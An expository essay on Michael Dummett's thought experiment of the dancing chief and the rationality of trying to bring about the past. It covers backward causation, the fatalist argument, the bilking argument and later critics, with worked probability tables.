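# Dummett's dancing chief: can it be rational to try to bring about the past?

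## The story of the dancing chief and where it came from

The dancing chief is a thought experiment about causation and time. The British philosopher Michael Dummett (1925–2011) used it to ask what is wrong with trying to bring about a past event. He argued, against most people's strong intuition, that this is not a mistake in logic if the person is prepared to give up the belief that one can always find out what happened independently of what one intends to do.

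Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, describes a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt every second year as part of their initiation. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to come home. Observers go with them and tell the chief when they return whether the young men were brave. The tribe believes that the chief's ceremonies influence the weather and the crops. He also dances to make the young men brave, and he does so on all six days they are away. The hunting ends on the fourth day, so on the last two days he is dancing to bring about something that has already happened or failed to happen.

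The dances rest on false causal beliefs, and Dummett does not want them to count as prayers to a god who might be listening. The idea that a dance can affect men two days' journey away is odd enough, but people generally think that trying to affect the past is far more absurd, and logically so. If they are right, it should be possible to talk the chief out of the last two days of dancing without changing his other beliefs. Since a logical absurdity stays absurd whatever the facts are, Dummett allows himself to arrange the facts in the chief's favour.

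When visitors tell the chief that only the first four days of dancing could make any difference, he answers that experience contradicts them. An earlier chief who shared their opinion danced only the first four days for several years, with disastrous results. The present chief twice fell ill after four days and had to stop, and both times the young men turned out to have behaved badly. There cannot have been many such trials, since the hunt takes place only every second year. But Dummett could add as many as he liked to the story, because the question is whether any record of this kind could justify dancing on the last two days. The chief also understands when dancing would be pointless. He says he would not dance after the party returns, because by then he knows how the young men behaved.

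Some retellings make the hunt sound like a battle. In Garrett's *Michael Dummett, Reasons to Act, and Bringing About the Past* (2020), the chief wants the men to have "fought bravely". Dummett's paper has a lion hunt, and its timetable matters because it places the last two days of dancing after the hunt. Garrett usefully stipulates that the chief has no other reason to dance, such as exercise, and that he wants the men to have been brave rather than to have made them brave himself.

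### Causes that come later than their effects

During his last two days of dancing, the chief assumes backward causation, in which a cause comes later than its effect. *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction* gives the stock example of a psychic who knows in advance that the *Titanic* will sink because the sinking somehow causes the knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), philosophers paid the idea little attention before the 1950s. No observed phenomenon seemed to require it, and many thought it was a contradiction. David Hume had defined a cause as an object followed by another, which rules out a cause that comes after its effect.

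Dummett accepts that causes in our world work from earlier to later, and he thinks this reflects an asymmetry in nature and not just a habit of speech. But he thinks the asymmetry could have run the other way. To show this, he imagines a community of intelligent trees who can watch the world and talk to one another but cannot intervene. The world they watch is like ours with the order of events reversed, except that Dummett leaves out people, because intention and memory are hard to describe in reverse. In this world, a sapling shrinks until it is a pip. An apple forms around the pip out of material in the soil, rolls along the ground with increasing speed, bounces a few times, then rises into the air and attaches itself to the branch of an apple tree.

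The trees would do badly if they tried to explain all this by earlier events. Nothing they could see when the apple began to roll would explain why it rolled then or in that direction. If they could follow every molecule in the soil, they could in principle predict the motion, but they would be left with a string of coincidences. All along the path, the molecules would happen to push the same way just as the apple arrived, and the pushes would always take it to an apple tree. Explanations based on later events would work much better. Dummett concludes that mere observers of such a world would have no particular difficulty with backward causation. He adds that humans can likewise only observe the heavens, and that the stars and planets could have turned out to obey laws of their own that ran from later to earlier.

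Agents face a difficulty that the trees don't, because the trees never act. Dummett holds that the concept of a cause goes together with the concept of doing things on purpose: if C causes D, and someone is able to bring C about, then it must make sense for that person to bring C about in order that D should occur. If C comes after D, the person does C in order that D should have occurred, which sounds absurd.

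### Changing the past and bringing it about

Dummett accepts the obvious objection that nobody can change the past, but denies that a person who acts for the sake of a past event must be trying to change it. His example is a father who hears on the radio that a ship sank in the Atlantic two hours ago and that there were a few survivors. His son was on board, and the father immediately prays for his son not to have drowned. Dummett knows of no other case in which ordinary people naturally do something meant to affect the past.

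Dummett had heard that Orthodox Jewish theologians regard such a prayer as blasphemous. In their view, even an omnipotent God cannot do what is logically impossible. They hold that altering the past is logically impossible, so the father mocks God by asking for it.

Dummett's report was second-hand and not quite accurate. According to the Jewish Review of Books' *The Limits of Prayer*, he heard it from the logician Georg Kreisel, and the ruling behind it comes from the Mishnah, the early rabbinic collection of law. In the Mishnah's example, a man on his way home hears a scream in the city and prays that it is not from his house. *Mishnayos Brachos Perek 9 Mishnah 3* calls this "a vain prayer", which is milder than blasphemy, and gives no logical argument for the ruling. *The Limits of Prayer* interprets the rule as one about acceptance, under which one may plead with God until the event is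 over and should then bless Him for the bad as well as the good. The traditional commentary of Bartenura is closer to what Kreisel reported, since it bases the ruling on the fact that what has occurred has occurred. Neither reading affects Dummett's argument, because he is answering the logical objection, whoever first made it.

Dummett replies that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the prayer. The father is asking God to have saved his son at the time of the disaster. He would be asking for a contradiction if he asked God to make it so now that a son who drowned did not drown. Dummett compares a prayer for a safe crossing, said before the ship sails. Everyone understands that as a request that the son not drown, not as a request that, if he is going to drown, God should make him not be going to drown. The comparison is harder to see in English because the future tense can also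 express a present tendency. When a newspaper announces that a marriage "will not now take place", it means that plans have changed, but what happens on the day is still whatever it was always going to be.

The whole discussion depends on the distinction between changing the past and bringing it about. Changing the past would mean making what happened not have happened, which is contradictory. To bring it about, someone would do something later that is part of why it happened as it did. People bring about the future in this sense without changing it, since nobody can make what will happen not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction, and treats a coherent notion of backward causation as requiring only influence on the past.

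Dummett gives a reason why the father's prayer is not only free of contradiction but also has a point, and any believer in an all-knowing God could accept it. Just as God will remember a prayer about the future when the time comes, he knew when the ship was sinking that the father was going to pray, and may have saved the son because of it. If people could have foreknowledge, the same reasoning would apply to ordinary actions, since someone could do something so that another person would have foreseen it and taken it into account. Philosophers disagreed about whether people could have foreknowledge. Bertrand Russell and A. J. Ayer thought it was the mirror image of memory, a faculty that people happen to lack. Others held that the future is not yet there for anyone to know, a view that Dummett thought confused. He did not pursue the question and turned instead to the chief, whose dancing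 does not depend on anyone's foreknowledge.

At the end of the paper, Dummett returns to the prayer and calls it a bad example, meaning an untypical one. The father prays only while he is in doubt. If his son's name is missing from the list of survivors, he may pray that the announcer made a mistake, but he stops once he is convinced that there was no mistake. His prayer therefore never conflicts with the ordinary ways of finding out about the past, and Dummett thinks this is why it comes so naturally. He still concludes that the theologians were wrong. The chief will have to go much further than the father and doubt his own observers because he intends to dance.

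### The 1954 symposium and "Click!"

Dummett had first defended acting for the sake of the past in 1954, ten years earlier, when he and Antony Flew, formerly his academic adviser, contributed the two papers to an Aristotelian Society symposium titled "Can an Effect Precede Its Cause?". Flew argued that the idea involves contradictions in terms, and Dummett gave a similar answer about the word "cause". Price and Liu (2018) quote his reasoning at length in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*. On this account, a cause sets off a process, which then continues without needing further explanation. The cause is simultaneous with its immediate effect and earlier than its remote effects, because the process takes time to reach them. An event that comes after the one to be explained is neither simultaneous with it nor earlier, so it cannot be its cause.

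Dummett nevertheless thought that if people observed that one kind of event always followed another, they could, under certain conditions, offer the later event as a "quasi-causal" explanation of the earlier one. He expected an opponent to object that it might then be reasonable to bring about the later event in order that the earlier one should have occurred, and that this is plainly nonsense. Dummett accepted the consequence but denied that it was nonsense.

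Dummett's example is a man who finds that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. He does this for several months and looks for an ordinary explanation, but finds none. Dummett held that it would be rational for him to go on saying "Click!" to keep the next letter from being a bill. One can object that the envelope already holds a bill or does not, so the word is either fruitless or redundant. Dummett answered that the man can believe the word prevented anyone from sending him a bill the day before, rather than that it turns a bill into a letter from a friend. Dummett conceded that if the man does say "Click!", he would have found no bill had he looked first. But it does not follow that the chances of a bill are the same whether he says it or not, because by saying the word the man himself produces good evidence that there is no bill.

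By 1964 Dummett had dropped the "quasi". Price and Liu point out that he now wrote of backward causation, and that he defended bringing about the past in the same sense in which people bring about the future. It is less clear how much his view had changed. Spellman (1982), in *Causing Yesterday's Effects*, argues that he took causal relations to be regularities in both papers. If so, the change is smaller than it looks, because in the first paper Dummett required only a dependable regularity between "Click!" and the absence of bills.

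### The bilking argument

An obvious test of the "Click!" example is for the man to hold each envelope up to the light and say "Click!" only when he sees a bill inside. Spellman lists seven contributions to the debate between the symposium and the 1964 paper. Of these, Max Black's, in 1956, was the one that turned this kind of test into a general argument.

Black imagined that Houdini, the stage magician, announces how a penny will land a minute before someone tosses it, and is always right. Suppose that nothing earlier explains his announcements and that they have no influence on the toss. The toss would then seem to cause the earlier announcement. *Max Black and Backwards Causation* (Garrett, 2022) quotes Black's response at length. Black proposed waiting until Houdini has spoken and then interfering, either by not tossing the penny or by learning to control the toss and making the penny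 land the other way. If this works, Houdini will no longer always be right. If it never works, the announcement must be influencing the toss, which would be extraordinary but would still be causation from earlier to later.

This is the bilking argument. To bilk is to cheat, and Garrett traces the word to Flew's half of the symposium; Black did not use it. *Bilking the bilking argument* (Roache 2009) sets out the simplest form, in which one waits for the alleged effect to occur and then tries to prevent the alleged cause. Success shows that the later event was not the cause, and repeated failure is a reason to think that the earlier event controls the later one.

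The intelligent trees are no defence against this. Roache extends to them an objection that Hanoch Ben-Yami had made to a similar story: if the trees could interfere with the apple, they could bilk it, and stipulating that they cannot does not change what kind of causation they are watching. Dummett needed a case with an agent who was free to act or not and could first learn what had happened. To bilk the chief, we wait until the observers report that the young men were cowards, and then ask him to dance. If he dances, the dance has not made them brave. If he finds that he cannot, it begins to look as though their cowardice stops him, and dancing was never in his power in the way he supposed.

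## Dummett's case that the chief can be rational

Most people would tell the chief that the young men have already been brave or cowardly, so nothing he does now can matter. On pages 344 and 345, Dummett points out that this is the fatalist's argument with the tenses changed. The fatalist claims that nobody ever has a reason to do anything for the sake of a later result. Since hardly anyone accepts that, Dummett asks what is wrong with the fatalist's argument and whether the chief can give the same answer. One could object that the hunt is over while the future is still to come. Dummett replies that this only repeats that one argument is about the past and the other about the future, without explaining why the difference matters.

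The argument is ancient. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, you are ill, and it is fated either that you will recover or that you will not. Whichever is fated will happen whether or not you consult a doctor, so consulting one is futile. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor. The entry accepts this reply but adds that it is not clear exactly where the argument goes wrong. Dummett needs to identify the faulty step to see whether it also fails in the chief's case.

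### The fatalist in the air raid

Dummett takes his example from London during the bombing, when he says the argument was very popular. The siren sounds and you set off for the shelter. The fatalist tries to stop you, and with slightly simplified wording the reasoning on pages 345 to 347 runs as follows:

1. Either you will die in this raid or you will survive it.
2. If you are going to die, you will die even if you take precautions.
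3. So if you are going to die, your precautions will be ineffective.
4. If you are going to survive, you will survive even if you take no precautions.
5. So if you are going to survive, your precautions will be superfluous.
6. Either way, it is pointless to take precautions.

Some philosophers reject line 1 because they think statements about an open future are not yet true or false. Dummett thinks this does not help much. These philosophers usually add that such a statement becomes true or false when the time comes, so the fatalist can start instead from the claim that "You will die in this raid" is either going to become true or going to become false. To block this argument too, they would have to hold that the future tense only describes present tendencies. Dummett expects most people to find this unacceptable, though he admits that someone who held it consistently would be hard to refute.

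He accepts lines 2 and 4, at least on many readings of "if". The simplest is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. On that reading, if you are going to survive, "If you take no precautions, you will survive" is true whether or not precautions affect your survival.

Dummett calls line 3 indisputable and finds the fault in line 5. The fatalist relies there on the familiar principle that an act did not bring about a result that would have happened anyway. Dummett compares this to Thomas Aquinas's rule that ignorance excuses a wrong act only if the person would not have done it had they known. But your precautions may be what saves you, and then your survival does not show that you would have survived without them.

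Dummett lets the fatalist keep the weak sense of "if" and shows that it does not lead to the conclusion. He avoids the obvious diagnosis, that "if" has a weak sense in line 4 and a stronger one in line 5, because the stronger sense is notoriously hard to explain. Suppose that you are going to take precautions and survive. On the weak reading, "If you take no precautions, you will survive" is true, but so is "If you take no precautions, you will die", because its first part is false. On page 348, Dummett counts precautions as capable of being effective when two conditionals hold: if you take them you will survive, and if you do not take them you will die. The fatalist has established only that if you take no precautions you will survive, which is compatible with both conditionals and so cannot show that precautions are useless.

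Stalnaker, in *Indicative Conditionals* (1975), finds this convincing but incomplete, because it does not explain why anyone falls for the argument. He doubts that the argument relies on two senses of "if", and thinks the error is in line 6. If you knew that you were going to die, and had not yet decided whether to take shelter, you could reasonably conclude that shelter was pointless. The same holds if you knew that you were going to survive. But during a raid you know neither, so you cannot combine the two conclusions, because each is reasonable only for someone who knows the outcome.

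Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, also finds the mistake in the final step, in a version of the argument about what you are better off doing. His example has three equally likely cases. A large bomb kills you whether or not you take shelter, a small bomb kills you only if you stay home, and if no bomb falls you survive either way. Bledin gives survival a value of 100 and death a value of −100, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of taking shelter. Taking shelter then has an expected value of about 32, and staying home about −33. The fatalist compares dying in the shelter with dying at home, and surviving in the shelter with surviving at home, but leaves out the comparison that matters when the bomb is small, between surviving in the shelter and dying at home.

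Charlow (2020), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, line 5. On this view, line 5 is false because reasonable precautions always have a point. They reduce risk, and someone who survives a raid would usually think the shelter may have saved them.

### The chief's reply

On page 350, the chief's visitors put the same argument to him in the past tense. If the young men have been brave, they have been brave whether or not he dances, so his dancing is superfluous. If they have been cowardly, it is fruitless. The chief can answer as Dummett answered the fatalist. He grants that if they have been brave, there is a sense in which they have been brave even if he does not dance. But it can also be true that if he does not dance, they have not been brave. To call his dancing effective is to say that they have been brave if he dances and have not been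 if he does not, and the chief says he has excellent empirical grounds for believing both. Dummett admits that this reply sounds sophistical, but it exactly copies the answer to the fatalist, so anyone who accepts that answer must accept this one too.

This works as a rebuttal, but its definition of effectiveness is very weak. If "if" is the material conditional, both of the chief's conditionals are true whenever he dances and the men have been brave, even if the two have nothing to do with each other. If he also scratched his nose on the fifth day, that was "effective" in the same sense. *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) argues that an act's futility depends on whether it has any influence on the goal, which is a causal or modal matter, and that the fatalist cannot settle this with premises that are true by logic alone. For the same reason, the chief cannot show that his dancing influences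 the men's bravery just by pointing out that two material conditionals are true.

The chief's empirical evidence supplies part of what is missing. In the years when nobody danced on the last two days, the hunts went badly. This gives him a reason to believe "If I do not dance, they have not been brave" that he would still have if he decided to stop dancing. He has no such evidence about scratching his nose. He also points out that he has no reason to believe the fatalist's conditional, that if he does not dance they have been brave.

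The chief also suggests it may well be true that if he were not going to go on dancing, the men would not have been brave. His record is consistent with this counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been otherwise, but a correlation does not establish it. The earlier chief who stopped after four days may also have neglected the young men's training. The present chief's two illnesses are better evidence, because he did not choose to stop, but the same sickness could have weakened the hunters. People who go to air-raid shelters also rely partly on a record of who survived, although they understand how a shelter protects them too. The fatalist argument does not bear on any of this, so if the chief is making a mistake, that argument does not identify it.

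### Dancing after a bad report

Stalnaker's diagnosis suggests a difference between the two cases. During the raid, nobody knows who will survive before deciding whether to take shelter, but the chief could find out how the hunt went before deciding whether to dance. The visitors use this in their next argument (p. 351). They say that if the dance can make the men have been brave, it should work just as well after the observers have reported that the men were cowards, since what the chief knows cannot change what the dance does. But if it worked then, it would change the past, which is impossible. So it cannot work before the report either.

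The chief could reply that the dance works only when he doesn't know whether the men were brave. Dummett thinks we could then dissuade him only by attacking his whole system of causal beliefs. But Dummett does not let the chief say this, because such beliefs would be so unlike ours that the story would have no moral for us. The chief has to hold that the dance itself brings about the bravery. We can then fairly ask him to dance when the observers have reported cowardice.

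Dummett thinks that this demand, unlike the fatalist argument, has no counterpart for future events. Suppose a gardener believes that watering makes seeds sprout. We can ask her to water them in any conditions we like, but not on an occasion when they are not going to sprout, because she cannot identify one independently of whether she intends to water them. According to Dummett, we can know about the future only by predicting it from causal laws or by knowing our own intentions. If the gardener can predict that the seeds will fail because they are dead, she cannot also believe that she can make them sprout. If her knowledge that they will fail rests on her intention to let them dry out, she gives up that intention as soon as she agrees to water them. Dummett adds that things might be different if people had foreknowledge.

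Like any bilking test, the challenge seems to leave only two possibilities. Either the chief dances although the men were cowards, or his limbs will not move, for no apparent reason. In the second case, the men's bravery seems to be what makes dancing possible, so by trying to dance the chief could find out whether they had been brave, but he could not cause them to have been brave.

### What the experiments could show

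On page 353, Dummett argues that these are not the only possibilities. The chief has relied on two beliefs: (i) his dancing is positively correlated with the young men's earlier bravery, and (ii) dancing is in his power. At first he also assumes that (iii) he can know whether the men were brave independently of whether he intends to dance, and the challenge depends on this third belief. Dummett imagines the chief accepting the challenge many times, with each attempt ending in one of three ways.

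Sometimes the chief dances and the men turn out to have been cowards. This counts against (i), but does not refute it. A significant positive correlation between dancing and bravery is enough to give him a motive, so the dance doesn't have to guarantee bravery. There have been failures before, and he counts this as another. He would have to stop believing in the correlation only if such cases became frequent.

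At other times something with an ordinary explanation stops him, such as a neighbouring tribe marching to attack or a snakebite. The chief can reasonably call the snakebite an accident, rather than say that the men's cowardice caused it in order to keep him from dancing. If accidents of this kind kept happening, (ii) would be in doubt. Dummett suggests comparing how often they happen with the rate in a control group of attempts to dance, made when the men are known to have been brave or when nobody yet knows how they behaved. If accidents were much more common after reports of cowardice, that would need explaining, even though each accident already had its own explanation.

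The last possibility is that the chief dances and later learns that the observers were lying, perhaps because someone had bribed them. The men had been brave, so the dance is no exception to the correlation, and nothing prevented the chief from dancing. He can still believe (i) and (ii), but he has less reason to believe (iii), because what he thought he knew about the hunt was false. If this happens fairly often, and the other two outcomes stay rare enough, the experiments will not make the chief give up either of his original beliefs.

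However, they will have changed his attitude to the observers. On page 355, Dummett explains why the chief used to see no point in dancing after a report. Even if he didn't think the observers infallible, he may have thought it so likely that they were telling the truth that dancing would make no significant difference to the probability that the men had been brave.

Suppose, for example, that the probability of bravery is 0.9 if the chief dances and 0.2 if he does not. Suppose also that the observers are equally accurate whether the men were brave or cowardly, and whether or not the chief dances. The table gives the probability that the men were brave.

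| What the chief has heard | If he dances | If he does not dance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 20% |
| A report of cowardice from observers who are right 99.9% of the time | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| A report of cowardice from observers who are right 70% of the time | 79% | 10% |

In the second row, for example, the men were brave and the report is false on 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 of all the occasions on which he dances. The men were cowards and the report is true on 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 of them. The chance that the men were brave is therefore 0.0009 out of 0.1008, or about 0.9%.

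The rows differ because the reports change the odds of bravery by different amounts. Before any report, the odds are 9 to 1 if the chief dances and 1 to 4 if he does not, so dancing multiplies them by 36, as it does in the other two rows. But a report of cowardice from the more accurate observers divides the odds by 999, which leaves bravery very unlikely whatever the chief does. A report from the less accurate ones divides the odds by only about 2.3, and dancing easily outweighs that.

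With the accurate observers, the chief can be confident that the men were cowards whether or not he means to dance, because his intention changes the probability too little to matter in practice. With the unreliable observers, he should think the men were probably brave if he is going to dance and probably cowards if he is not. He then can't decide what to make of a report without also deciding whether to dance, which is what it means to give up (iii).

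The chief could learn from the experiments how accurate his observers are. When he danced after a report of cowardice, the report would prove false less than 1% of the time if the observers were 99.9% accurate, but about 80% of the time if they were 70% accurate. Dummett thinks the chief would probably also come to treat his dancing as a reason to deny such a report, even with no other evidence against it.

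Dummett partly acknowledges a difficulty here when he points out that the chief could have discovered the correlation only by relying on ordinary reports. If those reports are unreliable, so is the record that supports (i). The correlation would still be visible in the example, since observers who were right 70% of the time would report bravery after 66% of the hunts for which the chief danced and after 38% of the others. But to know that the true figures were 90% and 20%, the chief would need an independent way of finding out how often the observers were wrong, such as another witness or a confession of bribery. If he rejected unfavourable reports only because he had danced, he would be counting successes that nobody had checked.

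### Which belief to give up

On pages 356 and 357, Dummett concludes that the three beliefs are incompatible in the sense that someone who holds all of them can always carry out a series of actions that will force them to give up at least one. If the chief can find out before dancing whether the men were brave, and can dance whenever he likes, he can keep dancing after hunts in which they were cowards until the correlation breaks down. If it does not break down, either something keeps stopping him from dancing or the reports keep proving false.

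This result depends on Dummett not letting the chief say that dancing works only when he doesn't know what happened. If the chief could say this, no dance after a report would count as a test, and he could keep all three beliefs. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, denies that intentionally bringing about a past event makes sense only if the agent's knowledge is restricted.

The same three beliefs are incompatible for future events, and there people give up (iii) without noticing. The gardener thinks watering is correlated with sprouting and that she can water if she chooses, but she does not expect to know, independently of whether she intends to water the seeds, whether they will sprout. Dummett thinks the real difference between past and future is that people believe they could in principle find out about any past event independently of their present intentions, but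 accept that they will never be able to do this for many kinds of future event.

On page 357, Dummett writes that if things turned out differently from the way they do now, people could reasonably abandon "the first of these beliefs" and keep the other two. This is easy to misread because he has just listed the correlation first. He must mean the belief about knowledge, which is (iii) here, because without the correlation the chief would have no reason to dance. Dummett has also been discussing the belief about knowledge since the previous sentence, and he contrasts it with the two beliefs that someone needs in order to act for the sake of a past event.

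Dummett expects most people to give up (i) or (ii) before (iii), because of what he calls a prejudice that (iii) must hold for every type of event. But if someone preferred to give up (iii), he writes, "I cannot see any argument we could use to dissuade him." Such a person could sensibly speak of doing something in order that an earlier event should have happened. Dummett's claim depends on what experience turns out to be like. He does not suggest that anyone has had a run of results like the chief's, or that people should doubt (iii) as things are. The chief's motive also depends on treating a correlation as enough reason to act. Evidential decision theory, the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news, treats correlations this way.

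On page 358, Dummett describes a position between giving up (iii) entirely and insisting that the chief can always dance if he tries. If the chief is more likely to fail to dance when there is ordinary evidence that the men were cowards, this suggests that their bravery makes dancing possible. The chief can concede this to some extent and still hold that his intention to dance makes it more probable that the men were brave, even when he has grounds for thinking they were not. Dummett adds that much depends on whether the earlier event has an ordinary causal explanation, presumably because training and temperament might already account for how the men behaved. He finds the chief's attitude "paradoxical and unnatural", but knows of no rational consideration that would force anyone to abandon it.

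In the last paragraph, Dummett wonders whether (iii) is part of what people have meant by "You cannot change the past". If so, the saying looks like a tautology but also expresses the belief that one can in principle find out, independently of what one intends to do, whether any given past event happened. Dummett thinks this belief is what makes bringing about the past seem impossible.

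## The case against the chief, and whether the past can always be checked first

Dummett thinks the chief can reasonably keep dancing, but only if he stops believing that he can find out about the hunt before he dances. Dummett's opponents argue that giving up this belief isn't enough. Some rely on the bilking argument, and others hold that the past is fixed in a way that no experiment could put in doubt.

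### When the tests succeed

Suppose a fast runner can bring news of the hunt to the village on the fifth day. A tester who wants to bilk the chief ties him up whenever the men were brave and has him dance whenever they were cowards. Tying him up corresponds to Black's test with Houdini and the penny, and having him dance is the challenge Dummett's visitors make. If the runner is always right and the tester always succeeds, the chief will never dance after a brave hunt, however good his earlier record was.

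Garrett separates two arguments that Black drew from such tests. In the first, Houdini has already spoken when the tester stops the toss, so the toss would have to cause his announcements on some occasions and not on others. Black thought this hard or impossible to reconcile with how people use the word "cause". He preferred the second, a dilemma in which either the tester can prove Houdini wrong or the announcement is influencing the toss.

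Garrett thinks neither argument shows that backward causation is impossible. Events of one kind can have different causes on different occasions. For example, one switch may normally keep a lamp on, while a second takes over whenever the first is up. Similarly, the toss might cause the announcement when the coin is tossed, and preventing the toss might cause the announcement when it isn't. As for the dilemma, testers could have the power to prove Houdini wrong without ever using it. If they sometimes use it, his failures on those occasions don't settle what caused his announcements on the others.

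Garrett admits that this makes the causation "wildly disjunctive". Forgetfulness, a sudden death or a lightning strike could each prevent the toss, and whichever did so would have to cause the earlier announcement. He accepts this because he agrees with Hume that we cannot rule out any causal connection, however bizarre, before consulting experience.

In *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction*, Garrett concludes that if someone had prevented the toss, the announcement would still have occurred, with a different cause. This may save backward causation, but it doesn't help the chief. If the same holds for him, the men would still have been brave if someone had tied him up after a brave hunt. He would then have no reason to dance, even if his dancing did cause their bravery. He has a reason only if the men would not have been brave without his dance, so he needs any attempt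 to stop him dancing after a brave hunt to fail.

### When the tests keep failing

If the rope always broke and the runner always got lost, Black would conclude that the men's bravery was somehow making the chief dance. Roache describes a world in which this kind of explanation does not get rid of backward causation. She adapts a story by the philosopher Michael Tooley in which a wall that only light can pass through divides the world into two regions. Life on each side looks normal to the people who live there, but everything on the other side seems to run in reverse. Cricketers on one side watch golf balls on the other fly from the ground to a golfer's club and settle at the golfer's feet. One day part of the wall collapses, and a sceptic from each side crosses over to bilk what they have been watching.

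Roache argues that the two sceptics, who are used to opposite directions of causation, cannot both succeed. According to the bilking argument, if one succeeded, that would prove that all causation runs in the direction familiar to that sceptic. Nothing in the story favours either of them, so she concludes that neither can succeed. A defender of Black could say that the events the sceptics have seen cause their failures. But this causation would run one way for the golfer and the opposite way for the cricketer, so the world would still contain both directions. The cricketers can also explain each failure in an ordinary way, although the explanation lies in the golfer's own future. They see the visiting golfer walk backwards onto the pitch looking frustrated, fail in reverse to stop the bowler, and run backwards home.

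This argument is weak because Roache begins by supposing that causation runs in opposite directions on the two sides. Ben-Yami had already denied, in *The impossibility of backwards causation* (2007), that this could happen even in divided worlds like Tooley's. Roache's solution also gives up belief (ii), that the act is in the agent's power, which the chief wants to keep. She accepts that if backward causation is possible, people are in some sense not free to prevent the later event once the earlier one has occurred.

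Mellor put a related argument in terms of probability in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. His target was causal loops, in which an event helps to cause itself. The chief's tests would produce a loop if the dance worked, because the men's bravery would affect the report, the report would affect whether he danced, and the dance would affect their bravery. Mellor imagined four sequences of events, all equally common. In the chief's case they would be:

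| The men were | The report is | The chief |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | Brave | Dances |
| Cowardly | Cowardly | Does not dance |
| Brave | Brave | Does not dance |
| Cowardly | Cowardly | Dances |

The men were brave in half the cases in which he danced and in half of those in which he did not. Mellor held that a cause must make its effect more likely, so the dance cannot cause their bravery. The last two rows are the ones a successful tester produces.

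The encyclopedia's main objection is that Mellor stipulates these equal frequencies, when he needs to prove that all four sequences could occur in the same circumstances. It also describes a world in which two events occur together 70% of the time and each of the other three combinations occurs 10% of the time. Each event then raises the probability of the other from 1/2 to 7/8, which is supposed to show that a loop is consistent with Mellor's definition. This reply is weak, because any two positively correlated events raise each other's probability, and most correlations are not loops. But the first objection is sound. A tester who had accurate news and control of the dance could produce Mellor's frequencies, but Mellor's argument does not show that such news must be available, which is what the chief denies when he gives up (iii).

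### The fixed past and what the chief may know

Many people would say that none of these tests matters, because the past is fixed and the future is not. Mellor (1987), in *Fixed past, unfixed future*, writes that this "needs no argument from me", but he still has to explain it. He holds that events are earlier or later than one another but that none is past or future in itself, and merely being earlier does not seem enough to make an event fixed. In Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, a planet's later positions determine its earlier ones just as much as the earlier ones determine the later. So an opponent who tells the chief that the past is fixed still has to say what that means. Dummett suggested that people believe they can always check the past before they act, and the chief is prepared to give up that belief.

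Broadie (2009), in *Backwards causation and continuing*, argues that the past and future differ in how events continue. A fire that destroys a house, for example, burns from one moment to the next until the house is gone. Broadie argues that even ordinary causation would make no sense if events did not continue in time, and that the direction in which they continue determines the direction of causation. If nothing can continue backwards, no cause can work backwards. This is a difficulty for the claim that the dance causes the bravery, since nothing in the story continues backwards from the fifth day to the fourth. Dummett had conceded something similar in 1954, when he called his explanations only "quasi-causal". The chief could avoid the word "cause" and rely on the correlation alone, but his case would then depend entirely on how good his record is.

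Some critics focus on what the chief is allowed to know. *The Philosophical Review* printed Samuel Gorovitz's "Leaving the Past Alone" directly after Dummett's paper. Hasan (2018) writes in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition* that Gorovitz and Ben-Yami were among those who took Dummett's defence to apply only when the agent does not know whether the past event occurred. Hasan thinks they were wrong to read this condition into Dummett's defence. Dummett does not let the chief say that the dance works only when he is ignorant. But the mistake is understandable, because the chief at first sees no point in dancing once he knows what happened. Later he dances after bad reports only because he no longer thinks they give him knowledge.

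Dummett described circumstances in which he thought it rational to believe that people can bring about the past. Drawing on discussions of special relativity, Ben-Yami also argues that these circumstances support the view that people cannot.

Garrett disagrees with these critics. In 2016 he argued that bringing about the past raises no conceptual problem that bringing about the future does not, and that it requires no limit on the agent's knowledge. In 2020 he reconstructed two sceptical arguments from Dummett's paper. He accepted Dummett's reply to the first, the fatalist argument, but not to the second.

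Ordinary actions give Garrett's position some support. Someone who knows that she will catch her train because she is going to run for it does not conclude that running is pointless. A chief who knew that the men had been brave because he was going to dance could reason in the same way. But he could also stay at home and see what happened, which would be another bilking test. And if he knew that they had been cowards, he would have no reason to dance.

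Garrett doubts that ignorance would protect the chief from bilking. Someone who had never heard of Houdini could stop the toss, and so could a falling tree. But a tree does not fall because of what Houdini has announced. If the men's bravery really depends on the dance, then in the years when an accident stops the chief, the men will mostly have been cowards, as they were when he fell ill. Accidents could show that the correlation was spurious, but (iii) matters so much because only a tester who knows how the hunt went can be sure of breaking a genuine correlation.

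### Can the chief trust his own record?

The chief answers the testers by distrusting his observers but, as Dummett concedes, their reports are also his evidence for (i), the correlation between his dancing and the young men's bravery. It seems he cannot reject the reports and still rely on the correlation.

Whether he can depends on the kind of mistakes the observers make. Suppose they are right 70% of the time, whether the men were brave or cowardly and whether or not he dances. Their mistakes will then make any correlation look weaker than it is, but cannot create one. The difference in reported bravery between years with and without the dance will be 0.4 times the true difference (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4), which is why the true difference of 70 percentage points in the earlier example shrank to 28 points in the reports. A chief who discovers that his observers are merely careless should therefore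 think the real correlation is stronger than the recorded one.

It is much worse for him if their mistakes depend on the dance. The observers come home to a village that believes in dancing, and they may judge the young men more kindly when they find the chief still at it. Suppose that the men are brave on half of all hunts, whatever he does:

| | Reports of bravery after brave hunts | Reports of bravery after cowardly hunts | All reports of bravery |
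|---|---|---|---|
| The chief dances | 90% | 42% | 66% |
| The chief does not dance | 58% | 18% | 38% |

The last column is the same as in the earlier example, but now the dance makes no difference to how the men behave. The chief cannot tell from his record alone which situation he is in.

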